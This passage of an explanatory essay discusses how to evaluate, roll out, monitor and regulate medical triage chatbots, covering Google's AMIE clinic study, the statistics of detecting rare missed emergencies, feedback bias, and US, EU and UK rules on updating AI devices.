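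Brodeur and colleagues conclude that such conversations before an urgent visit are safe and feasible. The claim of feasibility seems right, but on safety, no stops in 100 conversations is compatible with a true stop rate of up to about 3%. The supervisors also spoke up three times without stopping the chat. They corrected the date of an operation, asked more about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient turned out not to have, and clarified when a patient should seek emergency care. The last two interventions, which a chatbot on its own would not have made, are the study's most interesting findings for triage.

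The study cannot show how often AMIE misses emergencies, because clinic staff had already decided that none of the 98 patients needed emergency care. Even without that screening, 98 patients would be far too few. If one patient in 200 had an emergency, there would be a 61% chance that a group that size included none.

The study also left out pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints, and anyone without a laptop or desktop computer, which further limits who the result applies to. About half of the participants were under 50, but people over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent visits. Participants knew that a doctor was watching, which may have changed what they typed. The study had no comparison group that used a hand-built questionnaire, and Google's parent company paid for the work.

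The team also switched models during the study, from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, because the system had become slow after 50 conversations. They expected little loss of quality. Each model therefore handled only about 50 conversations, and even if none of those 50 had been stopped, the true rate of stops could still be nearly 6%.

Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* describes a larger study with the American healthcare provider Included Health. Random assignment would make the comparison with ordinary care much fairer, but the study would still need just as many emergencies to measure rare misses.

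### Releasing the new version in stages

Supervising every user as closely as in Boston is too expensive to sustain, and looser supervision can fail without anyone noticing. The Boston clinicians returned 60 surveys, and in 16 of them they reported not having had a chance to read the transcript or summary before the visit.

A developer can instead give the new version to a small share of users and increase the share if nothing goes wrong. The program should choose these users at random. If one region gets the new version and another keeps the old one, a local flu outbreak could look like an effect of the software.

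If a chatbot has 5,000 users a day and the developer first releases the new version to 5% of them, 250 people will use it each day, of whom one or two will have an emergency. If it misses 4% of emergencies, it will miss about one every 20 days. The developer would therefore learn almost nothing about missed emergencies from two weeks without one, and reaching 300 emergencies would take 240 days. Large faults would appear sooner. If the share of users told to stay at home rose from 60% to 66%, the developer could see it within about a week.

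After the switch, the old version can keep running silently as a check on the new one. Whenever the old version's advice is more urgent than the new version's, the chatbot could pass the case to a nurse before the user leaves. In the first example, a nurse would see 12 of the 16 cases the new version missed. The nurse would also have to handle many of the old version's false alarms, so a service might use this check only for the first few months or for the most dangerous complaints.

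Monitoring has to continue after the last stage, because users and diseases can come to differ from those in the training data. A chatbot that relies on another company's LLM can also change without its owner doing anything. Rerunning a stored set of cases every day would reveal at least the larger changes. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman, 2025) proposes concentrating extra monitoring on AI devices whose output is unpredictable and whose errors could seriously harm patients, and leaving the rest to existing safety processes. An LLM that gives triage advice meets both criteria. A hand-built checker is predictable, so it would probably not receive the extra monitoring, although the complaints about Babylon suggest that the existing processes can be slow.

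### Users who never report back

When a chatbot sends someone to hospital, the hospital's record may show whether the trip was needed. There is usually no further information about people told to stay at home, who may have recovered, gone to another doctor or died.

Asking users doesn't solve this, because the people who were harmed are less likely to answer. Suppose a chatbot tells 9,000 users to stay at home, and nine of them are having an emergency. A week later, it sends all 9,000 a message. Each of the nine has a 5% chance of replying, compared with 20% for the others. On average, the developer would receive about 1,800 replies, but only 0.45 reports of a missed emergency. The rate of missed emergencies among the replies would be about a quarter of the true rate, and there is a 63% chance that none would be reported at all.

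If 50 of the 10,000 users had an emergency, the chatbot missed nine of them, or 18%. Even someone who knows the true figure of nine in 9,000 may be wrongly reassured by it.

This imbalance can make a chatbot more dangerous over time. A team that improves it from feedback will hear about many needless hospital visits and almost no missed emergencies, so making the advice less urgent will seem like an improvement each time.

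The Boston researchers avoided most of this problem because all their participants were established patients of the clinic. Two people did not complete their appointment, and the researchers could see from the charts that both had later seen their doctor and come to no harm. Operators of public websites rarely know who their users are, so they usually can't check outcomes this way.

With consent, a developer could link sessions to hospital and death records, which is easier in a country with a single health service. These records can mislead, because a man who ignored advice to stay at home and reached hospital in time appears in them as a success, although the chatbot's advice was wrong. A cheaper option is to phone a random sample of the users told to stay at home, and to keep calling until nearly all of them, or their relatives, have answered. If 3,000 people were followed up completely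 and none had a missed emergency, the rate of missed emergencies among users told to stay at home would be below about one in 1,000. In the example above, the chatbot could still be missing nearly a fifth of all emergencies.

### The rules on changing a device that learns

If the developer retrains the model to remove some of the 12 new errors, the change may need approval from outside the company, depending on the country and how the regulator classifies the chatbot.

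In the United States, a company can have certain changes to a device approved in advance by submitting a plan for them. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. The agency reviews the plan along with the application for the device, and the company can then make those changes without a new application each time. Brown and Szewczyk explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) that changes outside the plan can still require a new application.

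A plan for a triage chatbot might allow retraining every three months if the new version makes no more than four new errors on 400 held-out emergency cases and none on a short list of conditions such as arterial dissection. A plan that required only a higher average score would have approved the version in the first example.

However, most makers of ordinary symptom checkers need no plan, because the FDA does not currently enforce its device rules for such software. American and British regulators were still working in October 2026 on frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

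Rule 11 of the European Union's Medical Device Regulation classifies software by the harm that decisions based on it could cause. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in Class IIa. It moves to Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health, and to Class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. The NHS Innovation Service describes a similar scale to British developers. Since a missed heart attack can kill, a literal reading of Rule 11 would put much triage software in Class III. The classification therefore depends heavily on how the maker words the product's purpose. Makers certify most Class I devices themselves, while an outside body assesses devices in the higher classes and must approve substantial changes to them. A pending revision of the device rules may change this.

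The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which now begin in December 2027 or August 2028, will also affect updates. Article 43 resembles the American approach. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider set out at the first assessment do not require a new assessment. Article 111 exempts most systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. That gives companies a reason to release early and then avoid large changes, including ones that would make the advice safer.

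British rules are being rewritten. According to the UK guidance *Appendix 1 symptom checkers*, a symptom checker that counts as a medical device is in Class I unless it allows "direct diagnosis", which puts it in Class IIa. Software that only directs people to suitable care, such as a GP or the emergency department, is unlikely to count as a device. A chatbot that ranks possible diseases may therefore face more regulation than one that only tells a man with chest pain whether to go to hospital, even though a mistake in that advice could kill him.

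The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which advises the British government, criticised this system in September 2026 for letting many AI products enter the market as Class I on their makers' own declaration, which leaves their risks poorly understood (HTN, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*). The commission also wants regulators to be able to authorise changes in advance, because the present framework makes it hard to keep models up to date.

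The government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations on 6 October 2026. Robinson (2026) reports in *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* that the MHRA was due to publish draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices by December 2026, and that a plan for carrying out all the recommendations was to follow by spring 2027. The government will also explore staged authorisation, which would let the health service use some promising tools earlier, under safeguards, while their makers collect more evidence.

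On 8 May 2026, the MHRA published separate draft regulations that include new classification rules. Hill Dickinson expects these rules to move some products into different classes (*Update to the medical devices regulatory regime*, 2026). In slides for IMDRF (2025), an international forum of device regulators, the MHRA listed predetermined change control plans for software among the planned reforms.

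Stricter British rules on monitoring devices after release took effect on 16 June 2025. The same slides note that reports of adverse incidents have risen month on month. The rise may reflect better reporting, more use or more harm. For a triage chatbot, the reports will still leave out most of the people who stayed at home and told no one.
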